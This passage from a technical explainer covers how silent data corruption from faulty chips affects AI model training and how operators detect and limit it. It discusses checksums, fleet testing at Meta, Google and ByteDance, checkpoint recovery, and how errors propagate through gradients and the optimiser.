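so ten modules reduce 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁷. But the machine now has ten voters. If each fails once in a million times, together they add 10⁻⁵ and the machine ends up worse than with a single perfect vote at the end. Lyons and Vanderkulk, in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability* (1962), studied this problem for a hypothetical computer by calculating the effect of imperfect voters and by simulating random component failures. Von Neumann had avoided relying on any single voter by carrying each signal on a bundle of lines and reading it from the state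 of most of them.

Early space computers used redundancy selectively. NASA describes some with three voting copies of the logic, and others with two copies of the memory that switched to the second copy when the first developed an error. Simultaneous failures at the same location in both memories would still bring down the system.

Full redundancy is expensive for AI. *V-ABFT* (Gao, Hua and Chen, 2026) puts the overhead of duplicating matrix multiplications at more than 200 per cent. A company that already needs tens of thousands of accelerators for one job is unlikely to buy two or three times as many to check the results.

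### Checksums on matrix multiplication

Matrix multiplication takes up most of the computing time in a large model, and it allows a much cheaper check, which Huang and Abraham introduced in their 1984 paper. Write **1** for a column of ones. Multiplying a matrix by **1** adds up each of its rows. In a product of several matrices the grouping makes no difference, so

(AB)**1** = A(B**1**).

The left side adds up the rows of the finished product. The right side predicts those sums from the inputs alone. Take

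A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]].

The product AB is [[19, 22], [43, 50]], with row sums 41 and 93. For the prediction, the rows of B add up to 11 and 15, and

1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41

3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93.

The same method predicts the column sums. The columns of A add up to 4 and 6, and multiplying (4, 6) by B gives 62 and 72, which match 19 + 43 and 22 + 50.

Now suppose a fault flips one bit of the 43 and turns it into 59. The second row adds up to 109 instead of 93, and the first column to 78 instead of 62. Both sums are 16 too high. The wrong entry must be where the second row meets the first column, and subtracting 16 restores 43.

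For matrices with *n* rows and columns, the product takes about *n*³ multiplications, while the sums for the row check take only a few times *n*² operations. At *n* = 4,096, the extra arithmetic is less than 0.1 per cent. The practical overhead is higher because the chip has to move more data. Gao and colleagues measured an average overhead of about 12 per cent on Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerator. *Not All Errors Are Equal* adds that data movement already limits how fast language models run in use, and that engineers would have to rewrite many low-level routines to check everything. It proposes checking only selected multiplications, which recovered most of the accuracy lost to injected faults with a fraction of the overhead of full checking. Several detectors in production fleets also rely on checksums.

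Errors can cancel in the sums. If the two entries in the top row are wrong by +5 and −5, the row sum is still right, but the column sums reveal the errors. If the bottom row is also wrong by −5 and +5, all four sums are correct and the check misses the errors. Huang and Abraham proved that two different valid matrices, with their checksums included, always differ in at least four entries. In exact arithmetic, the checksums can therefore always correct one wrong entry, but four wrong entries can form another valid matrix.

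Automatic repair is riskier than detection. Gao and colleagues describe a way to locate an error using only row sums. The system computes an ordinary sum and a weighted sum, which multiplies the first entry by 1, the second by 2, and so on. If only entry *j* is wrong, by *d*, the ordinary sum is off by *d* and the weighted sum by *jd*, so dividing the second error by the first gives *j*. But suppose the first and third entries are both too high by *d*. The sums are then off by 2*d* and 4*d*, the division gives 2, and the system subtracts 2*d* from the second entry, which was correct, so that both sums match even though three entries are now wrong.

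The method assumes at most one error per row, which is reasonable for particle strikes. Huang and Abraham likewise assumed one faulty processor at a time, and had each processor compute only one or a few entries. But a defective GPU can corrupt many values at once, so when a checksum fails, repeating the calculation on another chip is safer than correcting the result.

### How rounding hides errors

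The two sides of the checksum equation are equal only in exact arithmetic, because a real chip rounds them at different points in the calculation. The bfloat16 format keeps eight significant binary digits, so between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. If a row should add up to 301, one side may come to 300 and the other to 302. The test has to tolerate that difference, so it will miss an entry that is wrong by 1.

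Huang and Abraham recommended a small tolerance and accepted that rounding would cause some false alarms. Choosing the tolerance is difficult. A classical formula multiplies *K*, the number of products added up for each entry, by *u*, the relative rounding error of the format, and it is valid only if *Ku* is at most 0.01. *Calibrating the Checksum* (Khosla, 2026) reports that for *K* = 4,096, *Ku* is about 0.0005 in 32-bit arithmetic, 4 in float16 and 32 in bfloat16. The formula therefore gives no usable tolerance in float16 or bfloat16, the formats that AI mostly uses.

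Khosla measured the rounding differences instead, in 20,000 fault-free multiplications on one model of GPU, and extrapolated a tolerance that should cause one false alarm per million multiplications. The next step was to flip bits in the finished products:

| Bits flipped | Products in which the checksum revealed the error |
|---|---|
| One exponent bit | 304 of 400 |
| Sign bit | 156 of 200 |
| One of the higher fraction bits | 10 of 200 |
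| One, two or four of the lowest fraction bits | 0 of 600 |

Before collecting any data, Khosla set a detection target of 90 per cent for exponent bits, and the method reached 76 per cent. Lowering the tolerance would catch more errors but also raise more false alarms. Khosla also found a bug that could affect any such detector. Some flips made the checksum infinite or invalid, and the program's ordinary "greater than" comparison passed them as healthy.

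Gao and colleagues calculate a tolerance from the spread of the numbers in each matrix. In bfloat16 tests on moderately sized matrices, a check using this tolerance caught every flip in the four highest exponent bits and more than 99 per cent in the next one, with no false alarms in 100,000 trials per setting. It caught between 0 and 20 per cent of flips in the lowest exponent bit, depending on the data. Matrix units usually add up products in 32-bit precision and round to 16 bits only at the end, so Gao and colleagues suggest checking before the rounding. This check can be about a thousand times finer, but it requires changes to the multiplication routine.

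Gao and colleagues' method missed more errors in larger matrices. But Khosla varied *K* from 512 to 8,192, setting a new tolerance for each value, and saw no trend in how often the test caught a flipped sign. Khosla kept the number of entries in each row fixed, so the result doesn't cover longer rows.

Both experiments used artificial bit flips, and real defects may be harder to catch. In a trial cited by Khosla, checksums in 32-bit arithmetic flagged corruption on only one of 15 production machines known to be faulty. The researchers suspected most of the errors were too small to exceed the tolerance. The checksums would also miss errors outside matrix multiplication, where most of ByteDance's defective GPUs first failed.

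Integer arithmetic avoids the rounding problem because the two sums agree exactly unless something has gone wrong. Models that have been converted to 8-bit integers can use this. The tolerance then serves to skip repairs that hardly matter, rather than to allow for rounding. According to Khosla, the method in *ReaLM* ignores errors as long as accuracy falls by no more than 0.5 per cent. A limit on average accuracy can still let through an error that changes a few important answers.

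### Limiting the damage

Range limits reduce the largest errors. An engineer records a network's largest activations (the values that pass from one layer to the next) in fault-free runs, and the program then lowers any larger value to that limit. If fault-free activations never exceed 6 and a flipped exponent bit turns 0.5 into 1.7 × 10³⁸, a limit of 6 reduces the error to 5.5. *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* (2026) cites a 2020 method of this kind, FT-ClipAct.

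Applying a limit takes one comparison per value, but it misses zeros and plausible wrong numbers, which are the most common errors from defective logic. Language models also produce some very large activations in normal operation, so a tight limit would degrade a model that has no faults, while loosening it would let more errors through.

Some errors disappear without added defence. A common activation function replaces every negative number with zero, so an error that makes a negative number more negative has no effect. In *SAVE* (2025), Zheng, Xu and colleagues use such differences in vulnerability to decide what to protect. They assign the computations that depend on vulnerable bits to a small part of GPU memory that they regard as free of bit flips.

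Other methods change how the weights are stored. One, called weight scaling, multiplies each weight *w* by a constant *s* before storage and divides by *s* before use. If a fault adds *d* to the stored number, the network receives

(*sw* + *d*) ÷ *s* = *w* + *d*/*s*,

so the error shrinks by a factor of *s*. This suits formats in which each bit stands for a fixed amount. In bfloat16, a flipped exponent bit multiplies the number instead of adding to it, and dividing by *s* leaves the relative error unchanged.

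Protecting exponent bits is therefore a natural choice for such formats. *Bit-Flip Error Resilience in LLMs* (2025) presents FlipGuard, a method that combines this protection with additional training. It reduced the damage from injected flips in BERT and GPT-2, two early language models. Ko and colleagues' RangeGuard uses approximate correction, which keeps a stored number within a bounded distance of its original value instead of restoring every bit.

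*Rotated Robustness* (Liu and Chen, 2026) addresses the large activations themselves. When a network multiplies an activation *x* by a weight that is wrong by *d*, the result is wrong by *xd*, so the same flipped bit can be harmless or ruinous depending on the size of *x*. In OPT-125M, a small model, Liu and Chen traced the worst collapses under random flips to weights multiplied by a single channel of activations, which were about 30 times larger than typical ones.

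Their method spreads such peaks over many channels. Let X be the activations, W the weights and Q a rotation, a matrix for which QQᵀ = I, the identity matrix. Then

XW = X(QQᵀ)W = (XQ)(QᵀW).

The system stores the rotated weights QᵀW in advance and rotates the activations as they arrive. Apart from rounding, this doesn't change the output of a fault-free model. An isolated activation of 6, spread evenly over 4,096 channels, contributes 6 ÷ √4,096, or about 0.09, to each, so no single weight is multiplied by the full 6.

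Liu and Chen ran 2,000 trials per model, flipping random bits of the stored weights at a rate of three per 10,000. They counted a model as collapsed if its perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, rose above 100. The unprotected Qwen2.5-7B, which has about seven billion weights, collapsed in 3.15 per cent of trials. With rotation, it never collapsed, and its worst perplexity was 6.8, compared with 5.41 for the undamaged model. Its true collapse rate with rotation could still be as high as about 0.15 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. In OPT-125M, rotation reduced the collapse rate from 5.35 to 0.10 per cent.

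The paper describes these percentages as the chance that a single flip ruins the model. But if each weight takes eight bits, every trial on Qwen2.5-7B flipped more than 15 million bits, far more than functioning memory with an error-correcting code would let through. The experiment shows that rotation helps under extreme damage to stored weights, but it does not test errors from a defective arithmetic circuit. The protection slowed the models by 9 to 19 per cent and increased storage by less than 0.4 per cent.

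## Finding faulty chips in a running fleet

A chip that produces a wrong number stays in service after the number is corrected, and it can make more errors. Operators therefore look for defective chips at every stage from the factory to the training run.

### Tests before deployment

Chip makers test each chip in two ways. Scan tests load patterns of 0s and 1s directly into the chip's internal circuits and compare the response with the correct one. System-level tests run ordinary programs. Chip makers also use burn-in, running chips at raised voltage and temperature so that weak ones fail before delivery.

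Factory tests have to be short. According to Mitra and colleagues, manufacturers often consider it impractical to test a chip for more than several minutes, while tests in data centres can last several hours. Many scan patterns target simplified defects, such as a signal stuck at 0 or 1. A marginal chip works at most combinations of voltage, temperature and clock speed but fails at a few, and nobody has time to test every combination. Other chips get worse after they leave the factory. Of the defective chips that Google returned to vendors for analysis, 29 per cent failed tests that they had passed when new. Another 28 per cent had defects that the existing tests couldn't detect, and the vendors still had no working test for more than a third of these.

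*Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* (Dixit, Boyle and colleagues, 2022) describes the tests that Meta's machines go through before they do real work. The company that assembles the racks tests them for a few days to a week, and Meta then runs its own burn-in for between a few hours and a couple of days. Testing used to end there because engineers expected later faults to produce some visible symptom.

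Silent faults often produce no error reports, and they may depend on the numbers involved. Dixit and colleagues give the example of a processor that multiplies 3 by 5 correctly but returns 10 for 3 times 4, so only a test that includes 3 times 4 would expose the fault. Testing every input is impractical because there are 2⁶⁴ pairs of 32-bit numbers. At a billion multiplications a second, testing a single circuit at one voltage and one temperature would take about 585 years. A chip that passes a test can also fail it later. In one of Meta's experiments, a processor repeated the same calculation once a day and got it right for six months before it failed.

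### Conflicting figures for vendor tests

GPU makers supply diagnostic software for data centres, such as NVIDIA's Extended Utility Diagnostics. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, report that NVIDIA's tool finds 70 per cent of defective GPUs. Later studies at the same company report much lower detection rates. Zheng and colleagues report that synthetic tests miss more than 60 per cent of defective GPUs, and Lei and colleagues found that vendor tests lasting hours identified two of eight faulty machines. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *OpGuard*, identified 21 machines that corrupted data during training, all of which had passed the vendors' health checks.

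| Study | Test | What it was tried on | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | NVIDIA diagnostics | defective GPUs in production | 70% |
| Zheng and colleagues | hardware diagnostics | GPUs with confirmed silent corruption | 30% |
| Zheng and colleagues | GPU-Burn (continuous matrix multiplication) | the same GPUs | 20% |
| Zheng and colleagues | PEPPA-X (a search for inputs likely to expose errors) | the same GPUs | 37.5% |
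| Lei and colleagues | vendor diagnostics | eight faulty machines that had passed screening | 25% |
| Zhou and colleagues | vendor health checks | 21 faulty machines that had passed those checks | 0% |

Much of the disagreement comes from testing different groups of GPUs. Suppose a delivery contains 100 defective GPUs and the tests find 70. Only the 30 they missed enter service, and the same tests will do badly on those. If repeating the tests finds a quarter of those 30, their recall is 70 per cent for new deliveries and 25 per cent for GPUs in service. Lei and colleagues explain their low figure this way. The zero for Zhou and colleagues follows from how they counted, since a machine that failed the checks never started training. A repeat test can find something new mainly because faults come and go and chips age.

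Recall also depends on how many defective GPUs the engineers know about. If they know of ten and a test finds seven, its recall is 70 per cent. If a better method then reveals ten more that the test misses, recall drops to 35 per cent, although the test hasn't changed. Wan and colleagues published their figure before the two 2026 studies that used finer methods, so this effect probably accounts for some of the gap. Chance also matters, because a result of two out of eight is compatible with a true recall anywhere between 3 and 65 per cent.

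For a GPU that has already passed screening, 20 to 40 per cent is a better estimate of the tests' recall than 70 per cent, so a clean result is only weak evidence that a suspect GPU is sound. The tests are also slow and can disrupt training. Wan and colleagues needed more than eight hours of stress testing to find the faulty GPUs behind one incident. In another case, NVIDIA's tool removed a frequency lock that engineers had set, and training slowed down.

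### Testing machines in service

Meta tests its fleet with two programs. Fleetscanner runs when a machine is already out of production, for example for a firmware upgrade or a repair. It gives the processor known inputs and compares the results with stored correct answers. Ripple runs alongside the production workload in short bursts. Based on totals from Dixit and colleagues, a Fleetscanner test took about a minute on average and a Ripple test about 40 milliseconds.

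Of the cases Meta detected in one family of CPU defects, Fleetscanner found 93 per cent and Ripple found 77 per cent. Both found the same 70 per cent, which took Ripple about 15 days and Fleetscanner about six months. The 7 per cent that Ripple alone found appeared only when a processor switched frequently between test instructions and ordinary work, which doesn't happen in a long uninterrupted test. Meta reported that by 2025 Fleetscanner was covering the whole fleet every 45 to 60 days.

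These percentages leave out defects that neither program found. If the two programs found defects independently, the overlap would imply a total of

93 × 77 ÷ 70 ≈ 102

for every 100 detected, so they would have missed only about two. But Meta adapted Ripple's tests from the ones it ran out of production, so the two probably miss many of the same defects.

Hardware Sentinel, a third system at Meta, looks for faulty processor cores without running tests. It analyses exceptions, such as crashes, that programs raise during normal work, and looks for cores where the pattern is unusual. Crashes that keep occurring on the same core suggest a hardware defect, because a software bug should cause them on many cores. Meta says the system outperforms testing-based methods by 41 per cent across chip designs, applications and data centres. Its account doesn't define the measure, so the figure may not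 mean that the system finds 41 per cent more defective chips.

Google's experience makes such an advantage plausible. Its engineers may suspect a core if at least 80 per cent of a machine's operating system crashes occur on it, with at least five crashes in 30 days and at least three functions involved. The last condition helps to exclude software bugs, which tend to crash the same function repeatedly. Mitra and colleagues report that further testing confirmed silent corruption in more than 70 per cent of these cores and cleared fewer than 10 per cent. On one server platform, analysis of crashes and other suspicious events found 49 per cent of all defective machines. Tests after deployment found 29 per cent, and checks that programmers had built into important services found another 10 per cent.

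The method does much worse on GPUs used for training. When Zheng and colleagues applied Hardware Sentinel's approach to their defective GPUs, it detected 17.5 per cent of them and never identified which device was faulty. The approach depends on errors that eventually make a program fail, and a GPU that returns plausible wrong numbers may never cause a crash. Meta's 41 per cent figure therefore shouldn't be applied to training accelerators.

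### Checking the arithmetic during training

AEGIS, the system behind ByteDance's count of 18 incidents, checks the training calculations themselves. Lei and colleagues designed it to run low-overhead checks during training and confirm faults definitively afterwards. Both stages rely on deterministic computation, in which a healthy GPU returns exactly the same bits whenever it repeats a calculation with the same inputs and settings.

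AEGIS checks matrix multiplications using checksums that it computes in 32-bit precision, before the GPU rounds the product to bfloat16. In an injection experiment, these checksums revealed nearly every error as large as the typical rounding difference. Errors had to be about 10,000 times larger for checksums of the rounded values to reveal them as reliably, and in production those checksums never led the engineers to a faulty GPU. When a difference exceeds AEGIS's tolerance, the system queues the calculation for confirmation and temporarily raises the tolerance, for example by doubling it, then lowers it again after a quiet period. This keeps the number of confirmations manageable, but a small error soon after a large one may go unnoticed.

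Attention allows an even cheaper check. Each row of a matrix P holds the weights with which one word draws on the others, and a matrix V holds the information those words supply, so the output is O = PV. In training, the GPU receives the gradient of the output, dO, and computes the gradient of V:

dV = PᵀdO.

The weights in each row of P add up to 1, because the preceding step (softmax) scales them that way. With **1** again a column of ones, this means **1**ᵀPᵀ = **1**ᵀ, and therefore

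**1**ᵀdV = **1**ᵀPᵀdO = **1**ᵀdO.

So the columns of dV must have the same sums as the columns of dO. Take

P = [[1, 0], [0.25, 0.75]] and dO = [[4], [8]].

The entries of dV are 1 × 4 + 0.25 × 8 = 6 and 0 × 4 + 0.75 × 8 = 6. Their sum is 12, which equals 4 + 8. If a fault turns the 0.75 into 0.5, the second entry becomes 4, the sum falls to 10 and the check fails. The check also catches errors in the earlier steps that produce P if they change its row sums. If a fault changes the second row to (0.5, 0.5), the entries of dV become 8 and 4, which still add up to 12, so the check misses the error.

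AEGIS also compares the results of work that training programs do twice. To save memory, these programs discard many intermediate results and recompute them when they need them for the gradients. AEGIS reduces each version to a fingerprint that records, for every bit position, whether the number of 1s is odd or even. One flipped bit changes the fingerprint, but two flips in the same position cancel out. The method works for any repeated operation, including the simple ones that checksums on matrix multiplication don't cover. In a chain of operations, AEGIS compares only the final result, because an earlier error normally carries through to the end.

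Any fingerprint mismatch proves an error, so it needs no further confirmation. A suspicious checksum might only reflect rounding, so AEGIS saves the few rows or columns involved and queues the calculation to be repeated. GPUs in a pipeline regularly wait for data from one another, and they repeat the queued calculations during these pauses. Calculations still in the queue at the end of each step can run in a short fixed period. AEGIS dismisses the alarm if the repeat gives the same bits and reports the GPU if the bits differ. Engineers can then remove the GPU and restart from a saved version of the model.

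Repeating a calculation on the same GPU will not reveal a defect that produces the same wrong answer both times. Mitra and colleagues consider this unlikely to be a major problem in complex chips, because the chips' internal state differs between runs. Lei and colleagues saw only intermittent faults, but their method would tend to select for these. Consistent errors are also the easiest for stress tests to catch beforehand.

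Fingerprints found 12 of the 18 incidents, while checksums and related warnings found six, although AEGIS applied the checksums to only a sample of the calculations. The system slowed training by 0.86 per cent, which is about 300,000 GPU-hours out of 35 million. That is 17,000 GPU-hours per incident, which a cluster of 10,000 GPUs uses in 100 minutes. The slowdown seems justified, since a single undetected fault can spoil hours or days of work. Running every check would have slowed training by 1.6 to 2.4 per cent.

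Sampling can work because defective chips repeat their errors, but it may take a long time. If an operator checks a fraction *f* of the calculations at random, a chip makes on average 1/*f* errors before a check catches one. At 1 per cent, that is 100 errors. Google's median defective accelerator makes an error about every 1,100 hours, so it would take more than 12 years to make 100, unless they came in bursts. Sparse sampling will quickly find the chips that make errors most often but leave many others in service.

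The one fault that AEGIS is known to have missed occurred outside the part of the model it checked. ByteDance repeated whole training tasks to look for other misses and found none, though a rare fault could easily have produced no errors during those runs. Lei and colleagues also trained a model ten times on each of eight machines with a history of silent corruption. AEGIS found all eight, but no single type of check did, which supports combining several checks. The result is weaker evidence of the share of unknown faults that AEGIS would catch, because all eight machines were already known to be faulty.

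### Tracing an error to one GPU

Engineers often see that a training run has gone wrong without knowing which of thousands of GPUs is responsible. Meta describes a binary search, in which engineers repeat short pieces of training on smaller and smaller clusters until only the faulty machine is left. Wan and colleagues use a grid instead. With 24 machines numbered from 0 to 23, they first form six groups of four consecutive machines, and each group repeats a shortened version of the training job. If machine 13 is faulty, the run on machines 12, 13, 14 and 15 goes wrong. They then regroup the machines by the remainder when their number is divided by six and repeat the job, and the run on machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 goes wrong, which identifies machine 13 as the only machine in both groups.

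The grid works only if a single machine is faulty and its error appears in both rounds. A fault that shows up in one replay out of ten has a 1 per cent chance of appearing in both if engineers run each round only once. Zheng and colleagues estimate that using this kind of replay to find a fault visible in one training step out of 10,000 would take 2.9 times as much computing as the entire training run. Only 1.23 per cent of failures in 19 large ByteDance jobs required this search, since most had more obvious causes. Replaying a job on fewer machines can also mislead engineers. In an incident that Zhou and colleagues describe, a failure on 1,024 machines disappeared when engineers repeated the job on 512, because they had left out the faulty machine.

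SDCHunter, the system that Zheng and colleagues built, starts with the same kind of visible anomaly, such as a jump in the training loss or an unexplained crash. It then compares calculations bit by bit, which requires the whole training job to be deterministic. Random choices must follow recorded sequences, and the GPUs must add numbers in a fixed order, because rounding makes the result depend on the order. In bfloat16, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so adding 1 twice still gives 256, whereas adding 1 + 1 first gives 258. Without these controls, two healthy runs can differ from each other more than a faulty run differs from a healthy one. In one comparison, changing the number of GPUs altered the loss more than a defective GPU did. ByteDance keeps training deterministic at all times, and doing so changed the duration of a step by less than 0.01 per cent.

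The search has two phases:

1. SDCHunter splits the cluster into two halves that hold copies of the same model, and gives both halves the same text. As data pass from one part of the model to the next, it computes a short signature of the numbers and compares the halves. A mismatch narrows the fault to a small group of GPUs. Two halves that disagree can't show which one is wrong, so if necessary a third copy on spare machines decides by majority.
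2. Away from the main job, the suspect group and a healthy group repeat the training step in which the problem occurred. SDCHunter now compares every intermediate result and looks for the earliest difference, which identifies both the operation and the GPU that got it wrong.

The order of the phases saves a lot of time. Signatures between parts of the model slow training by less than 4 per cent, while checking after every operation makes it almost eight times as slow. Training can therefore resume within an hour without the suspect group, before anyone knows which GPU is defective. The second phase takes less than an hour more. Engineers then replay the same workload many more times to confirm the fault.

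By mid-2026, SDCHunter had handled 40 incidents at ByteDance. Zheng and colleagues report that it detected 100 per cent of confirmed defective GPUs, but these seem to be the same 40 that it had helped to find. In a more informative experiment with injected errors, SDCHunter caught 91 per cent of them, on average three steps after the error, while monitoring the loss caught 16 per cent, after an average of 127 steps. But SDCHunter's first phase normally replays fewer than 100 steps, so a fault that affects one step in 10,000 has only about a 1 per cent chance of appearing during the replay.

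SDCHunter starts only after an anomaly, so it would not have started in 15 of the 18 incidents that AEGIS found, because those caused no visible training failure. ByteDance runs it alongside tools that check for silent errors continuously. One of them, OpGuard, compares fingerprints at points where GPUs exchange data and adds about 1 per cent to the running time. Zhou and colleagues estimate that, in one case where a silent error had caused a crash, OpGuard shortened the investigation from 14 days to 30 minutes.

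### Removing the machine and restoring the run

Recovering quickly often means removing healthy machines too. When ByteDance's software cannot quickly tell which machine is at fault, it removes the whole pipeline group. Wan and colleagues give an example of a group of eight machines, of which typically only one or two are faulty. In a job with around 10,000 GPUs, they consider removing the group less wasteful than leaving the rest idle during a longer search. The removed machines then go through further tests. A GPU that passes should not automatically return to service, since an intermittent fault may not have appeared during the tests.

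Spare machines take over immediately if they are already running and have the software installed. Wan and colleagues choose enough spares to cover failures at least 99 per cent of the time. If each of 1,024 machines has a one in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day, about one will fail on average, and the chance of more than four failures is roughly 0.4 per cent. ByteDance keeps four spares for a job of that size. The calculation assumes that machines fail independently, but a faulty network switch can disable 32 at once.

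The new group of machines then loads a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights and other training state. Operators have commonly saved one every 30 minutes or every 100 steps, and they lose any work done since the last one. ByteDance's system can save one at every step by copying the data to other machines during idle moments, with less than 0.9 per cent overhead. It places each backup outside the original's group, so that removing a whole group doesn't destroy both copies. During a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs, up to 97 per cent of elapsed time went into productive training.

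Frequent checkpoints help most when a failure is obvious, because after a silent error the newest ones may already be corrupted. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, errors took an average of 127 steps to show up in the loss. With that delay, a job that saves every 100 steps will have stored one or two corrupted checkpoints, and a job that saves every step will have stored 127. With SDCHunter's delay of three steps, the job that saves every 100 steps would have about a 3 per cent chance of storing a corrupted one. For a fault that becomes visible once in 10,000 steps, Zheng and colleagues expect at least ten bad checkpoints. Operators therefore need to keep older checkpoints as well, even though restarting from them means repeating more work.

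If a check catches the error immediately, a much smaller repair may be enough. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* reports that recomputing the latest training step effectively limited the damage in models with 60 million to 1.3 billion weights. The defective chip still has to be removed. Meta warns that restarted runs will eventually fail again while it remains in the cluster.

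Deterministic training also lets engineers test a doubtful checkpoint by repeating the steps since an older one on healthy GPUs. The result should match the doubtful checkpoint bit for bit. This takes as much computing as the original steps, so it suits short intervals better than long ones. In a related design described by Meta, additional machines repeat randomly chosen steps throughout the run, and training stops if their results differ from those of the main job, though a match confirms only the repeated steps.

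## What silent corruption does to a model in training

If no check catches a wrong number, training continues with it. The error may disappear within the same step, or it may still affect the weights thousands of steps later.

### From a wrong number to a wrong gradient

Take a toy model with two layers, each of which multiplies its input by a single weight. The input is 1 and the weights are 2 and 3, so the first layer outputs 2 and the second outputs 6. Training then works backwards from the loss. Suppose the loss rises by 0.1 for each unit increase in the final output. The gradient for the second weight is 0.1 times that weight's input, or 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. The second layer also passes a signal of 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 back to the first layer, whose weight gets a gradient of 0.3 × 1 = 0.3.

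A fault that changes the first layer's output from 2 to 4 doubles the number the second weight multiplies. It also makes the prediction wrong, which changes the 0.1 and therefore every gradient the chip computes from this piece of text. A fault that changes the backward signal from 0.3 to 0.6 corrupts the first layer's gradient and, in a deeper model, the gradients of all earlier layers. A fault in the finished gradient of one weight affects only that weight.

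The copies of the model then average their gradients. With 1,000 copies, an error of 0.3 on one of them shrinks to 0.0003. Averaging helps much less when a flipped exponent bit has produced a number like 10³⁰, and it doesn't help at all with an invalid number (NaN, "not a number"), because any sum that includes one is also invalid. Meta describes how NaNs spread from one accelerator to the whole cluster and halt it. Even a large job may not dilute an error enough. In a ByteDance job on around 10,000 GPUs, Lei and colleagues recorded clear spikes in the loss and the gradients, which stopped after engineers removed a faulty GPU. After averaging, every copy makes the same wrong update, so comparing the copies' weights will not reveal the error.

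Most training programs then apply gradient clipping. They compute the gradient's norm, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If the norm exceeds a limit, often 1, they divide every entry by the same factor to bring the norm down to that limit. Suppose the limit is 1 and the norm is normally 2, but one corrupted entry raises it to 2,000. The program divides every entry by 2,000 instead of 2, so the corrupted entry ends up close to 1 and the correct ones shrink to a thousandth of their usual size after clipping.

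Clipping limits the size of a corrupted gradient entry but can leave it far larger than a typical entry. In a model with 60 million weights, a typical entry in a gradient with norm 1 is about 1 ÷ √60,000,000, or 0.00013. A corrupted entry that is close to 1 after clipping is about 7,700 times as large.

### How the optimiser prolongs an error

The optimiser is the part of the training program that turns gradients into changes in the weights. Large models commonly use Adam or its variant AdamW, which keep two running averages for each weight, *m* for the gradient *g* and *v* for its square. Leaving out some minor terms, the rule is

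*m* ← β₁*m* + (1 − β₁)*g*

*v* ← β₂*v* + (1 − β₂)*g*²

*w* ← *w* − η*m* ÷ √*v*

where *w* is the weight and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the changes. Typical values are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999.

Suppose one gradient is *K* times its usual size. It adds 0.1*K* to *m* and 0.001*K*² to *v*, in units of the usual gradient and its square. For large *K*, the first wrong change is about

η × 0.1*K* ÷ √(0.001*K*²) ≈ 3.2η,

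however large the error. But *m* shrinks by only a tenth per step, so the weight keeps moving in the wrong direction, by about 32η in total. At a learning rate of 0.001, that is 0.032, which is substantial because many weights are only a few hundredths in size. The other average, *v*, shrinks by just a thousandth per step. While it remains inflated, the optimiser divides correct gradients by too large a number, and the weight hardly learns. With *K* = 7,700, the weight would learn at less than a hundredth of its normal speed for about 1,800 steps.

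Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao observed extreme versions of this in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*. When they switched off clipping, a corrupted gradient made *v* infinite. Dividing by infinity gives zero, so the optimiser stopped changing the affected weights and training stalled. When clipping was on, an infinite gradient norm made the program scale every gradient to zero. In a large job, this would discard every chip's work for that step, and the optimiser would move the weights using only its memory of earlier gradients.

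### Training on machines known to be defective

For *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), Ma, Pei and colleagues obtained 15 servers that a cloud provider had withdrawn because they computed wrong results. They paired each with a healthy server and ran identical, deterministic training on both, so any difference had to come from the hardware.

To study single operations, the researchers corrected each defective server's results after every operation, using those of its healthy partner. Twelve of the 15 servers made errors. On average, 2.9 per cent of the numbers produced by the attention layers were wrong on the worst server, compared with fewer than one in 100 trillion on the best. Errors came in bursts, and on two servers the error rate peaked in the first few steps. Some wrong numbers differed from the correct ones by factors of more than a trillion, although a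 relative error can be that large simply because the correct value is close to zero.

Next, Ma and colleagues let errors build up during one training step and then reset the weights. The resulting gradient error was small. Even on the worst server, its norm never exceeded 5.1 per cent of the correct gradient's norm.

Finally, Ma and colleagues trained a 32-layer model on each server without correcting any errors. The loss curves on the defective servers were almost identical to the healthy server's, but their weights drifted steadily away from the healthy server's weights. One server made no errors for 450 steps, and then its weights also began to drift quickly. The weights on most servers drifted at similar speeds, although the servers' error rates differed by many orders of magnitude. Ma and colleagues conclude that the errors only trigger the divergence and that the training process then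 amplifies it. If so, a single tiny error may change the final weights about as much as thousands of errors do.

Corruption can change a model's weights without making the model worse. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an existing language model, by training it further on six sets of multiple-choice questions, using defective servers and a healthy one. The models from most of the defective servers were about as accurate as the model from the healthy one, and their answers differed from that model's no more than a change of seed would have caused. The seed is the number from which the program derives random choices in training, such as the order of the examples.

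The exception was a server on which the loss spiked near the end of training on one set of questions, and the resulting model got every test question in that set wrong. On other servers, the loss spiked midway and the models recovered. Each test ran entirely on one defective server, with no healthy servers to dilute the errors, so the tests probably overstate the effect of one such server in a large job. But they lasted only a few thousand steps, and the pretraining runs (training from scratch on general text) showed no loss spikes, which do occur in real pretraining.

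### Why unstable training is more vulnerable

Pei, Lausen and Karypis (2025), in *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*, looked for the conditions under which such errors do lasting harm. They pretrained a model for 5,000 steps on each of 12 defective servers and varied two settings that can make training unstable, the learning rate and β₂:

| Learning rate | β₂ | Final loss on healthy hardware | Worst result on defective hardware | Servers with a loss more than 0.5% higher |
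|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.95 | 2.675 | +0.17% | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.95 | 2.635 | +0.32% | 0 |
| 0.005 | 0.95 | 2.613 | training diverged | 5 |
| 0.0005 | 0.99 | 2.704 | +0.27% | 0 |
| 0.0005 | 0.999 | 2.758 | +3.08% | 6 |

The highest learning rate gave the best model on healthy hardware but the worst outcome on defective hardware. A developer who tunes training for speed may therefore make it more sensitive to faults. Pei and colleagues attribute the effect of β₂ to instability, but the size of the optimiser's updates may also contribute. A very large wrong gradient moves a weight by about 6 times the learning rate if β₂ is 0.95, and by about 32 times if it is 0.999.

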